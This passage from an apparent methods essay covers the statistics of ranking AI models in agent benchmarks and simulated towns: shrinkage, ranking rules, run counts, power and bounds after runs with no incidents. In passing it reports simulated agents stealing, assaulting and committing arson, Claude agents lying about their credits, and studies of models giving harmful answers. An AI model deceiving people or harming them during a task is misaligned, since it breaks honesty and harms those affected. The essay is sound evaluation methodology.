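Analysts who agree on the estimates can still reasonably rank the models in several ways. They can sort the shrunken scores. They can simulate many plausible tables, as when calculating rank intervals, and sort the models by their average place. Or they can count how often each model comes first in those tables.

The three rules agree when all models have the same run variance and number of runs, but they can all differ otherwise. The table shows what the top three under each rule would be if Business Arena's scores and standard deviations had come from three runs per model, with the between-model variance unchanged. The calculations use all fifteen models.

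| Place | By shrunken score | By average simulated rank | By chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5 ($154,900) | Fable 5 (2.17) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (36%) |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro ($153,700) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2.49) | Fable 5 (32%) |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol ($151,900) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.58) | GPT-5.6 Sol (30%) |

Gemini's true average is the most uncertain of the three. It is far ahead of everyone in many simulated tables, which makes it the most likely leader. But it also falls to fourth place or lower in many others, which worsens its average rank, whereas Fable 5 rarely falls that far.

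Laird and Louis proposed ranking by average simulated rank because it accounts for this uncertainty. In their data, a single-sex school ranked first on raw results for pupils with low verbal reasoning scores. The school had no such pupils, so its result was an extrapolation with a huge margin of error, and it fell to 14th after shrinkage. Another school ranked second by shrunken score but third by average rank, because its estimate was much less precise than that of the school that overtook it.

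Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) argue in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* that the right ranking rule depends on what the ranking is for. Average ranks minimize the squared error between estimated and true ranks, and they also work well for many other purposes. But for finding the top 10% of hospitals, ranking them by their probability of belonging to that group works better. Raw scores are a poor basis for either task because they tend to put the noisiest units at both ends of the table. Sorting by statistical significance is also flawed because it favors the most precisely measured units.

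For Business Arena, a buyer who wants the highest expected profit should use the shrunken score. A laboratory that can study only one model further, and wants the best chance of picking the true leader, should use the third rule. A published list is probably best ordered by average rank. The publisher should name the rule, since choosing one after seeing the results would make it easy to favor a particular model. Lin and colleagues add that even the best possible ranks can be poor estimates, so the list should come with a measure of its accuracy.

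Shrunken scores also give a poor count of how many models pass a threshold, because they lie too close together. With one run per model in Business Arena and the same run variance for every model, their standard deviation would be only about 79% of that of the true scores. In 1998, the statisticians Shen and Louis proposed *triple-goal estimates* to solve this problem. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes how the method estimates the spread of the true values, then estimates the ranks, and then gives each unit the value that fits its rank. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) still uses the method to compare the sites of a trial. The method's main weakness is that it relies heavily on a good prior.

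### Four or five models say little about the group

Shrinkage requires an estimate of the between-model variance, and that estimate is imprecise when a table has few models. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from about half to 2.5 times the estimate with fifteen models, and from about a third to 14 times with four. School tables have the same problem. For one English education authority, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated a between-school variance of 4.06 with a standard error of 3.2.

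In Emergence World, the four single-model towns averaged 217 crimes, and Gemini's town had 683. If the standard deviation between runs were 246 crimes, as in the invented town that sometimes collapses, the shrunken estimate for Gemini could be anywhere from 217, if luck explained all the differences between the towns, to about 660, if luck explained almost none of them.

This is a good reason not to publish a single shrunken figure for four models. But using the raw score doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming that w is exactly 1. It would be better to fit a full hierarchical model, with a prior based on similar simulations if any exist, and show how the answer changes with the between-model variance.

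With Business Arena's ten runs, Gemini stays first among the shrunken scores unless the between-model variance is below about 0.83 billion, a third of the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the variance starts at about 1.28 billion, so Gemini stays first throughout that interval. Second place is less certain, because Fable 5 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol if the variance is below 1.47 billion, which is within that interval.

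### Do the models belong to one population?

Shrinkage treats the models as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, we could swap their names without changing our expectations. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter assumed this by default for institutions, after adjusting for differences such as pupils' earlier grades. The assumption is harder to defend for AI models. A developer's flagship should do better than a cheap model from two years earlier, and two versions of Claude Opus probably have more in common with each other than with DeepSeek.

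Exchangeable models can differ widely in quality, but known differences between them should go into the calculation. The usual solution is to shrink each score towards the average of comparable models, or towards a prediction based on features such as price or release date. In Business Arena, the eight proprietary models, which include the top three, average about $125,000, while the seven with downloadable weights average about $59,200. Shrinking each score towards its own group's average, with a between-model variance of 1.49 billion within groups, gives $173,900 for Gemini, $163,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $161,400 for Fable 5. Each is within $500 of the model's earlier estimate.

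The choice of group matters little here partly because there are ten runs. With one run, the group average would make up much more of each estimate, and a developer could complain, with some justification, that its score depended on which competitors the researchers had included. Goldstein's (2014) review, *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation*, reports a similar difficulty with American teacher rankings, whose intervals tend to be wide and sensitive to the statistical model's assumptions.

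### Hiding a dangerous outlier

The most serious objection to shrinkage in a safety ranking is that it makes a model that is far more harmful than the rest look closer to normal. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used each surgeon's own record to identify three of the 17 whose patients' death rates differed significantly from the state average, two worse and one better. After shrinkage, only one surgeon still stood out. Some of the lost warnings may have been false alarms, but a patient would want to know about a real one.

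Because w depends on the evidence, a dangerous model with enough consistent runs would keep nearly all of its score. Researchers can also replace the bell curve in the prior with a distribution that has longer tails. The calculation then treats an extreme score as evidence of an unusual model and shrinks it less.

A shrunken score is the wrong measure for judging whether a model is dangerous. Lin and colleagues discuss ranking units by the probability that their true value exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a regulator considers an average of 500 crimes unacceptable. One model has a shrunken estimate of 400 crimes with a standard deviation of 50, and another has 350 with a standard deviation of 150. The second model has the lower estimate, but its chance of exceeding the threshold is about 16%, compared with 2% for the first. A regulator who wants to avoid missing a dangerous model should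 therefore investigate the second one first, and could choose to investigate models even when this probability is well below 50%.

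## How many runs are needed to tell two models apart?

Researchers have to choose the number of runs before seeing any results. The number they need depends on how much the models differ and how much each model's results vary from run to run. For some claims about simulated towns, four runs of each model are enough, while others would take thousands.

### The formula

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare the averages of two models with that power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs

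n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

runs. Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' results between runs, and δ is the true gap between their averages that the study should be able to detect.

A difference counts as significant only if the observed gap is at least 1.960 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.842 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its center. The true gap δ must therefore be 2.802 standard errors. The square of the standard error is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n, so δ² = 2.802² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n. Solving for n gives n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ². For 90% power, the multiplier is 10.5 instead of 7.85.

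Because δ is squared, detecting half the gap takes four times as many runs. Doubling both standard deviations also quadruples the number.

The formula assumes known standard deviations. Researchers who estimate them from a few runs need slightly more runs than the formula gives.

### Easy and hard pairs in Business Arena

The two leading models in Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, differ by $19,621 in average final net worth, with standard deviations of $66,641 and $47,185. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level would take about 136 runs per model (7.85 × (66,641² + 47,185²) / 19,621²). Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times.

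The same calculation gives three runs each for GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, which are $61,739 apart and vary less. Standard deviations estimated from so few runs are imprecise, and allowing for this raises the number to four or five.

| Pair | Gap between averages | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 | $61,739 | 3 (4 or 5 in practice) |
| Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | $38,252 | 11 |
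| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | $19,621 | 136 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | $4,663 | 1,225 |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 | $880 | About 23,900 |

All five pairs come from one table with a reliability of 0.944, so a single recommended number of runs for the whole benchmark would be far too high for some pairs and far too low for others.

With ten runs per model, a study has only about a 12% chance of detecting a true gap of $19,621 between the top two models. The observed gap would have to be at least $50,600 to be statistically significant, more than two and a half times the true gap. Small studies that report only significant differences therefore exaggerate their size.

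If both models' results follow bell curves, the number of runs needed can also be calculated from how often a single run of the better model beats a single run of the other.

| The better model wins | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 498 |
| 60% | 123 |
| 70% | 29 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 90% | 5 |

### Which gap to plan for

These examples use the observed gap as δ, but that gap is only an estimate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, its standard error is about $25,800, which is larger than the gap. Shrinkage reduced the estimated gap to about $11,600, and detecting a gap of that size would take 389 runs per model.

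δ should usually be the smallest gap that would change a decision. A shop owner who would switch models only for an extra $40,000 needs 33 runs of each to detect that gap. One who would switch for an extra $10,000 needs 524. Detecting the $880 gap between the two Opus models would take 48,000 runs, which isn't worthwhile because a difference that small hardly matters to a buyer.

Comparing many models requires even more runs. With Tukey's method and fifteen models, a gap has to reach about 3.4 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be statistically significant. This raises the multiplier from 7.85 to about 18, so the top pair would need about 310 runs each.

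### Yes-or-no outcomes

Some simulation results are binary, such as whether the town collapsed. If one model's town collapses in every run and another's never does, a few runs are enough to tell the models apart.

Suppose two models have four runs each, and all four runs of one model collapse while none of the other's do. If the choice of model made no difference, every set of four runs would be equally likely to be the four that collapsed. There are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight, and in only two of them do all four belong to the same model. The probability of this split by chance is therefore 2/70, or p = 0.029. This calculation is *Fisher's exact test*.

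If two models are equally good, the probability that all of one model's runs outscore all of the other's is 2/20, or 0.10, with three runs each, so even a perfect split can't pass a test at the 5% level. With five runs each, the probability is 2/252, or 0.008. Four models form six pairs, and dividing 5% by six to account for the multiple tests gives a stricter threshold of 0.0083. A perfect split with five runs per model falls just below this threshold, so five runs are enough to test all six pairs, though only a perfect split would pass.

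But four runs of each model are enough only if the split is perfect. Suppose one model's town collapses 90% of the time and the other's 10% of the time. Four runs of each would split perfectly, and so pass the test, only 43% of the time. With five runs of each, a comparison of a single pair of models can pass the test with one exception among the ten runs, which raises the power to 74%.

When both models sometimes collapse, the earlier formula applies with p(1 − p) in place of σ², where p is the model's collapse rate:

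n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Collapse rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 |

The number of runs in the first row is somewhat too low, because the bell curve is a poor approximation with so few runs. For rare events, halving both rates roughly doubles the number of runs needed. A model with a 1% collapse rate would collapse only about 23 times in 2,316 runs, and those few collapses provide nearly all the information. Counting disasters in simulated towns will therefore rarely show which of two models is less likely to cause one.

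When an outcome varies in degree, comparing totals often takes fewer runs than comparing how often it happened at all. Recording only whether a town had any crime treats a town with one theft the same as a town with 683 crimes.

### What Emergence World's repeat runs could show

Emergence AI could answer some questions about its town by publishing a one-line result for each run it has already completed. In the runs it chose to show, the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns lost all their agents and the Claude and Gemini towns lost none. If every repeat run ended the same way, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many runs Akkil and colleagues mean by "several times".

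| Runs per model | Chance of a perfect split for one pair | Chance that all four models are this consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.0065 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |

The last column tests all four models together. If each model had three runs and six of the twelve runs collapsed, there would be 924 ways to choose which six. In only six of those would every model either always collapse or never collapse. Three consistent runs per model would therefore be strong evidence that the choice of model affects survival in this town. But showing at the 5% level that a particular model survives more often than another would take four consistent runs each for a pair chosen in advance, or five each to test every pair.

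The repeats may have been less consistent than this, because a world could keep its broad character while its number of survivors changed. In the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt, one run ended in survival and two in collapse under identical rules.

Survival can't separate Claude from Gemini, whose agents all lived, or Grok from GPT-5-mini, whose agents all died, but crime totals might. If every Gemini run had more crimes than every Claude run, the probabilities for a single pair would be the same as in the table, because the argument about perfect splits applies to any result that can be ordered and doesn't assume a normal distribution. With such a split, four runs of each model would be enough to rank Claude above Gemini for lower crime.

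Claude and GPT-5-mini are harder to tell apart. Claude's agents committed no crimes and GPT-5-mini's committed two. If Claude's agents never commit a crime and GPT-5-mini's commit at least one in half of their runs, the formula gives eight runs per model. Fisher's exact test, however, needs 12 per model to reach 80% power.

The number of runs needed to tell Grok's world from the mixed world depends on which published crime count for the mixed world is right. The blog post's total is 169 crimes above Grok's, and the paper's is 54 above it. If both worlds have a standard deviation of 115 crimes, detecting the larger gap takes eight runs of each world, and detecting the smaller one takes 72. Agreeing on what counts as a crime could therefore reduce the number of runs needed more than a better experimental design would.

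### What published studies found

Most research on this question concerns single agents, or models answering questions without tools. Their scores probably vary less between runs than the outcome of a simulated town does.

Bjarnason and colleagues used their 60,000 attempts at fixing software bugs to work out how many runs future comparisons would need. A run is one attempt at all 500 problems. Across their twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation and 51 at the highest.

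These numbers match the formula, which assumes that results follow a bell curve. The researchers tested this assumption on their twelve sets of ten runs, and eleven sets passed. The test is weak with only ten values, but averages over 500 problems tend to follow a bell curve, unlike crime totals from a simulated town that sometimes collapses.

Their table also suggests that a single run per agent can detect a 10-point improvement, but this works only if the researchers know the standard deviation from earlier work.

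Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often a single run puts models in the wrong order. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and read short texts. Averaged over all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 81.5% right, GPT-5 79.6%, Llama 3.1 70B 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.2%. Mehta then picked one of the ten answers at random for each model and question, ranked the models, and repeated this 10,000 times. Of these rankings, 29.3% differed from the ten-run ranking.

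The errors came largely from narrow gaps, such as the 1.9 points between the top two models and the 1.5 points between the bottom two. A different set of four models could give a much higher or lower error rate. Mehta's interval for that rate, 28.4% to 30.1%, is less informative than it looks because it is about as wide as the random error from using 10,000 draws would make it. More draws would narrow it without any new data on the models.

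Repeated runs aren't always independent samples, as a technical problem in the same study shows. Gemini 3 Pro at first took the same steps in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting until Mehta changed a second setting. After that, the model took an average of 3.2 different sequences of steps per question. Had Mehta not caught this, Gemini would have looked extremely consistent, and the power formula would have given far too low a number of runs.

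Two runs may be enough, according to *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each of these four settings three times, which produced twelve single-run rankings. Ten of the twelve put at least one pair of models in a different order from the combined result of the three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, and the researchers recommend two as a cost-effective default.

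That recommendation is too optimistic, because the researchers treated the three-run result as the true order. Two runs make up most of that result, so they were bound to agree with it fairly well, and three runs agree with it perfectly by definition. A fairer test would compare two runs with a larger, separate set of runs. The study does support a narrower point about large gaps, since going from one run to three never changed whether the researchers found a model to differ from a reference model.

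*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration 30 times to get narrower intervals, although a preliminary power analysis had shown that nine runs would be enough to detect a troublesome amount of variation. On one set of questions, the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. If the scores follow bell curves, telling the two strategies apart would take about 15 runs of each, and telling the two models apart would take about 6 runs of each.

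*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* simulated an online forum 30 times with a different seed each time, and is the closest published example to a simulated town. It does not compare models, but it reports how much the results varied between runs, which is needed to estimate how many runs a comparison would take. The forum had an average of 904 comments per run (standard deviation 46) and an average toxicity score of 0.143 (standard deviation 0.016). If a second model's results varied as much, detecting a 5% difference in the number of comments would take 17 runs per model, and detecting a 10% difference in toxicity would take 20.

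Results from a town like Emergence World probably vary more between runs than the forum's do. The forum's agents keep no memories and see at most three earlier messages in a thread, so a quarrel can't easily carry over into the next week. Each forum run also averages over about 600 users, compared with ten in the town. According to the forum study, nearly all studies of this kind report a single run, so there is little other evidence for estimating how many runs are needed.

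Even with 30 runs, the researchers had low statistical power for some comparisons. They used 99% confidence intervals to compare the simulation with 30 month-long samples of a real forum. The intervals for daily active users overlapped, but the researchers calculated that they had only a 47% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. Overlapping intervals in a small study are therefore poor evidence that two simulations, or two models, behave alike.

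### Shared world seeds

Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by running both models once with each seed in a shared set of world seeds and comparing the two results for each seed. If a seed produces a poor market, both models trade in it, so its effect partly cancels out of the difference between their results.

The saving depends on the correlation r between the two models' results with the same seed:

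n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) / δ²

Here n is the number of seeds, with one run of each model per seed. If the standard deviations and gap were like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce n from 136 to 111, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 72.

These figures are hypothetical because Pan and colleagues used only one seed for the main ranking. They could have covered ten markets with the same number of runs by running each model once on each of ten seeds.

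They did use matched seeds to test simple rule-based trading programs. A program that responded to unexpected events, such as supply problems, finished with an average of $106,693, compared with $103,106 for one that ignored them. The responsive program did better on eight of the ten seeds. This is weak evidence that it is the better program, because two equally good programs would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. A program that acted on misleading signals did worse than the one that ignored events on all ten seeds, a split that two equally good programs would produce only 0.2% of the time.

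Shared seeds probably help less with language models. A seed doesn't fix their replies, and two models soon create different situations even in the same world. If a seed makes it rain on the third day, it rains in both towns, but by then the towns may be so different that the rain affects them differently. In a town where most of the variation comes from the agents' conversations, r could be close to zero. Sharing seeds would then save almost no runs, though it would do little harm.

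Business Arena can also save a run partway through and let different models continue from that point. This gives them the same history and should make their results easier to compare. But the comparison measures how the models handle a situation that another model created. If all the models continue from one saved run, the researchers also learn about only one such situation.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce the number of runs needed. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation of one combination rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature 0, which would nearly triple that number.

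### Stopping early

A study can also start with a few runs, add more in batches, and stop once the answer is clear. This saves money when the true gap is larger than expected. But if researchers test at the 5% level after every batch and stop at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five equal batches, the overall probability of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

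*Sequential designs* keep repeated looks at the data from raising the false positive rate by setting a stricter threshold for each look. If researchers plan to look twice, halfway through and at the end, they can use a significance threshold of 2.9% both times, which keeps the total probability of a false positive at 5%.

For the top pair in Business Arena, this design would need up to 151 runs per model instead of 136. But if the true gap were $19,621, the study would have about a 46% chance of stopping after 76 runs per model and would use about 116 on average. If the models were equally good, it would nearly always use all 151.

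Researchers have to fix the schedule before they start. If they add runs only after a disappointing result, or stop once the runs happen to look consistent, the calculation is no longer valid. They should also report every run, including those done before a change of plan.

Sequential designs take longer because later runs have to wait for earlier ones. If a simulated town uses live news and weather, a 15-day run may take 15 real days. Two rounds would then take a month, and testing after every run could take most of a year. Running two or three large batches is a sensible compromise.

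### Spending runs on the close contenders

Pan and colleagues gave every model the same number of runs, which is fair for describing the whole table but inefficient for finding the best model. MiniMax M2.5 came last by a wide margin, so another five runs of it would add almost no evidence about which model is best.

*Ranking-and-selection* methods start with a few runs of every model and then concentrate further runs on those that could still rank first. One common rule gives each challenger runs in proportion to (σ/gap)², where σ is the standard deviation of its results across runs and the gap is its distance from the leader. The leader gets enough runs to compare it with the challengers. Applied to the published Business Arena results, the rule would assign about 50% of all runs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32% to GPT-5.6 Sol and 11% to Fable 5. The other twelve models would share the remaining 8%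 (the shares are rounded).

A simpler version would split the same 150 runs into two stages. Each model would first get five runs, and the top three would then share the remaining 75, for a total of 30 each. Five runs are probably enough to choose the top three, since random halves of the published runs produced the same three 98.7% of the time. If Gemini's true lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is $19,621, the chance of ranking the two correctly would rise from 78% to 91%. However, the lower places would be based on half as many runs.

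The 25 new runs also give a less biased estimate of each finalist's score, because the winner's curse affects only the five runs used to choose the finalists.

Selection methods and significance tests control different errors. A selection method guarantees picking the best model with, say, 95% probability whenever it leads by at least some amount that matters. If the lead is smaller, either model is an acceptable choice. For two models, this replaces the 7.85 in the formula with 2.71. A buyer choosing between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol who wants to be right 95% of the time if the true gap is $19,621 needs 47 runs of each instead of 136.

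The buyer needs fewer runs because they have to choose one of the models anyway and lose little by picking either if the two are equally good. A newspaper that announces a winner between two equally good models has made a false claim, so it should use the significance test, which requires more runs.

In a safety study, the models that need extra runs may be near the bottom of the ranking. If a regulator wants to know which models exceed a limit on harmful acts, extra runs should go to the models whose averages are close to that limit, whatever their rank.

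### What the runs would cost

Repeated runs are cheap for short tasks. Mehta estimates that running an agent three times costs $0.03 to $0.15 per question. Longer tasks cost much more. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for their 120 benchmark runs, or about 213 million per run. At that rate, comparing two agents would take about 3.8 billion tokens with 9 runs each, or about 15 billion with 36 runs each. They acknowledge that this is an obstacle for academic groups with little computing power.

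Akkil and colleagues do not report the cost of a run of their town, but their action counts allow a rough estimate. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took about 4,100 actions each, so ten such agents would take about 41,000. If each action requires one model call with 10,000 input tokens, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens, the input alone would cost about $400 per run. The call length and the price are assumptions, and a flagship model could cost many times more.

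| What the study should show | Total runs | Cost at $400 per run |
|---|---|---|
| One model always collapses and another never does | 8 | $3,200 |
| The same, with all pairs of four models tested | 20 | $8,000 |
| Collapse rates of 10% and 30% differ | 118 | $47,200 |
| Two averages as close as Business Arena's top two differ | 272 | $108,800 |
| Collapse rates of 1% and 2% differ | 4,632 | About $1.9 million |

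At these prices, a company that sells AI systems could easily afford the runs in the first two rows. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for publishing a single run of each town, though it is a reasonable one for not measuring small differences between them.

A limited budget can cover more runs if each one is shorter. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns both died out within a week, so a study of early collapse could stop every run after seven days and do about twice as many runs as a 15-day study for the same money. But it would miss slower changes, such as crime in the Gemini town, which was still rising on the last day. Adding agents to each run is usually a worse use of the money than adding runs, because the same chance events can affect all the agents in a run.

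Researchers should also budget for all the runs at the start, because providers retire models. Nobody can now add runs of the original Grok town, for example.

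## What does a run without incidents show?

Fortune described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. But one run without crime is very weak evidence about how likely Claude's agents are to commit crimes in another run.

### How large could the risk still be?

Let p be the chance that a run contains at least one crime. If runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out any p so large that n clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest value we can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

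p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the chance of an incident per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just below 5% |
| 299 | Just below 1% |

After one clean run, we can't rule out that a model's town has crime in 95% of runs, because such a model would still produce a clean run one time in 20. Five clean runs are too few to rule out a 45% risk, but that figure is an upper bound, not a best guess.

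For larger n, p is about 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without any complications, but only for more than 30 patients. With ten runs the rule gives 30% instead of 26%, and with two it gives an impossible 150%.

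The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level, which can be useful in small pilot studies. At 80% confidence, five runs without incidents give an upper bound of 28% on the chance of an incident per run.

Akkil and colleagues don't say whether their repeat runs of the Claude town were also free of crime. If there were five runs and none had any crime, the 45% bound would apply.

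A clean record also depends on how carefully anyone looked for incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a method detects only half of the runs that contain an incident, the bound after ten clean runs doubles from 26% to 52%. Emergence World's logs should record every successful punch, theft and arson, but the crime count leaves out other misconduct, such as the Claude agents' lies about their credits. Fifteen days without incidents are also little evidence about what would happen on day 30.

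### Zero crimes in thousands of actions

A run without crimes looks much safer when the risk is calculated per action instead of per run. Akkil and colleagues report that Kade, the risk researcher in the Claude town, took 1,826 actions without a crime. Ten agents as active as Kade would take about 18,000 actions, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of one crime per 6,000 actions, compared with a 95% risk per run.

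If the actions were independent, the per-action and per-run results would be equivalent. The next run would also contain about 18,000 actions, so at a rate of one crime per 6,000 actions, it would have a 95% chance of at least one crime.

The per-action bound is wrong when the actions share one history. As an extreme example of the design effect, suppose 30% of a model's towns turn violent and one in ten actions in those towns is a crime, while the other 70% of towns have no crime. Across all runs, 3% of actions are crimes, which is 180 times the supposed upper bound. But anyone who runs the town once has a 70% chance of seeing no crime and calculating that bound.

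*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) avoids this mistake when testing how often an automated evaluator accepts a signal where there is none. It found no false acceptances among 20 components, which puts the upper bound on the false acceptance rate at 13.9%, below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Counting by component and test regime gives 54 clean cases and a bound of 5.4%, but the researchers used that count only as description and based their safety verdict on the 20 components.

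A shared cause can also make a combination of events much more likely than it would be if the events were independent. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a two-step task in which an agent succeeds at each step 1% of the time on average. If the steps are independent, the agent completes both on the first try 0.01% of the time. If one hidden condition decides both, it does so 1% of the time, a hundred times more often. In a simulated town, the hidden condition could be a feud that started on the first day.

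The same researchers calculated how many later attempts a clean test record covers. Suppose testers start an agent at each of four steps of a dangerous task, ten times per step, and it fails all 40 times. An operator wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results justify that confidence for 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they justify it for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't check. Agents in a simulated town are probably closer to the second case, because they keep their memories, credits and allies, so a plan that fails one day can continue the next.

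### Why incidents come in bursts

Many analysts would model crime totals with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently at a steady rate. The variance of the count then equals its mean, so a single run seems enough to estimate a margin of error.

Agents in these towns retaliate, so their crimes are not independent. On the first day of the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the day. In the mixed town, Kade's three violations all came in one episode on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Counting them as three independent lapses would exaggerate how much we know about Kade.

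The bursts can be large. In the mixed town, the language model that labelled every action flagged 43 on April 7, 162 on April 8 and 44 on April 9. Over all 17 dates, the variance of the daily count is about 39 times its mean, whereas the two would be equal under a Poisson model. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the flags include mentions of crimes and the count fell close to zero after most agents had died.

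For the paper's total of 237 crimes in the mixed town, a Poisson model gives a 95% interval of 207 to 267. If the variance is 39 times the mean, the interval is about 49 to 425. This may still be too narrow, because it assumes that a violent day doesn't make the next day more violent. Repeating the run is a better way to measure the uncertainty, because the spread between totals then includes the effect of bursts of violence.

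Clean runs can limit estimates of how often incidents happen, but not of how severe they are. Under a Poisson model, five clean runs would put the average at no more than 0.6 crimes per run. But if crimes come in bursts, the average could be much higher, because five clean runs are consistent with incidents in up to 45% of runs. If each run with incidents had 683 crimes, like the Gemini town, the average would be about 308.

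### When two models both score zero

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of an incident per run and model B has a 10% chance. If researchers run each model five times, both will have a clean record 56% of the time, so they will tie despite a tenfold difference in risk. With ten runs each, this still happens 32% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident from model B, and 299 for model A.

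In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a similar tie between two real models. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to trick people into revealing their bank details, and had another model judge the answers. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Which of the two looked safer changed after about 1,000 answers per request.

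Upper bounds can also mislead when only one of two models had an incident. Suppose model A has no incidents in ten runs and model B has one. The rule of three gives A an upper bound of 30%, while B's observed rate is 10%, so A looks worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for encouraging such inconsistent comparisons. In drug regulation, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects that didn't occur in trials look more common than they are. The comparison should use the same kind of figure for both models. The exact 95% upper bound is 26% for A and 39% for B.

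### Average harm, frequency or the worst run?

When some runs contain incidents, researchers have to choose what to compare. In this invented example, three models have ten runs each, and a run counts as serious if it contains at least 100 crimes.

| Model | Crimes in the ten runs | Mean | Serious runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight runs with 0, two with 150 | **30** | 20% | 150 |
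| B | Nine runs with 20, one with 400 | 58 | **10%** | 400 |
| C | Seven runs with 60, three with 110 | 75 | 30% | **110** |

Each model is safest by a different measure. The mean is the right measure when harms add up and someone can compensate the victims, as with small thefts from a shop. An operator who must shut down a service after any serious incident should compare models by the share of runs with a serious incident. The operator can also use that share to calculate how risk grows with use. If 1% of runs are serious, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 63%.

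The worst run matters most when the damage can't be undone, for instance if everyone in the town dies. But the worst result so far is a poor estimate of the worst that could happen. If runs are independent and no two results are equal, there is a 91% chance that another 100 runs will include one worse than the worst of the first ten. Comparing the worst runs of two models is also unfair if one has had more runs, since each run is another chance of a bad result.

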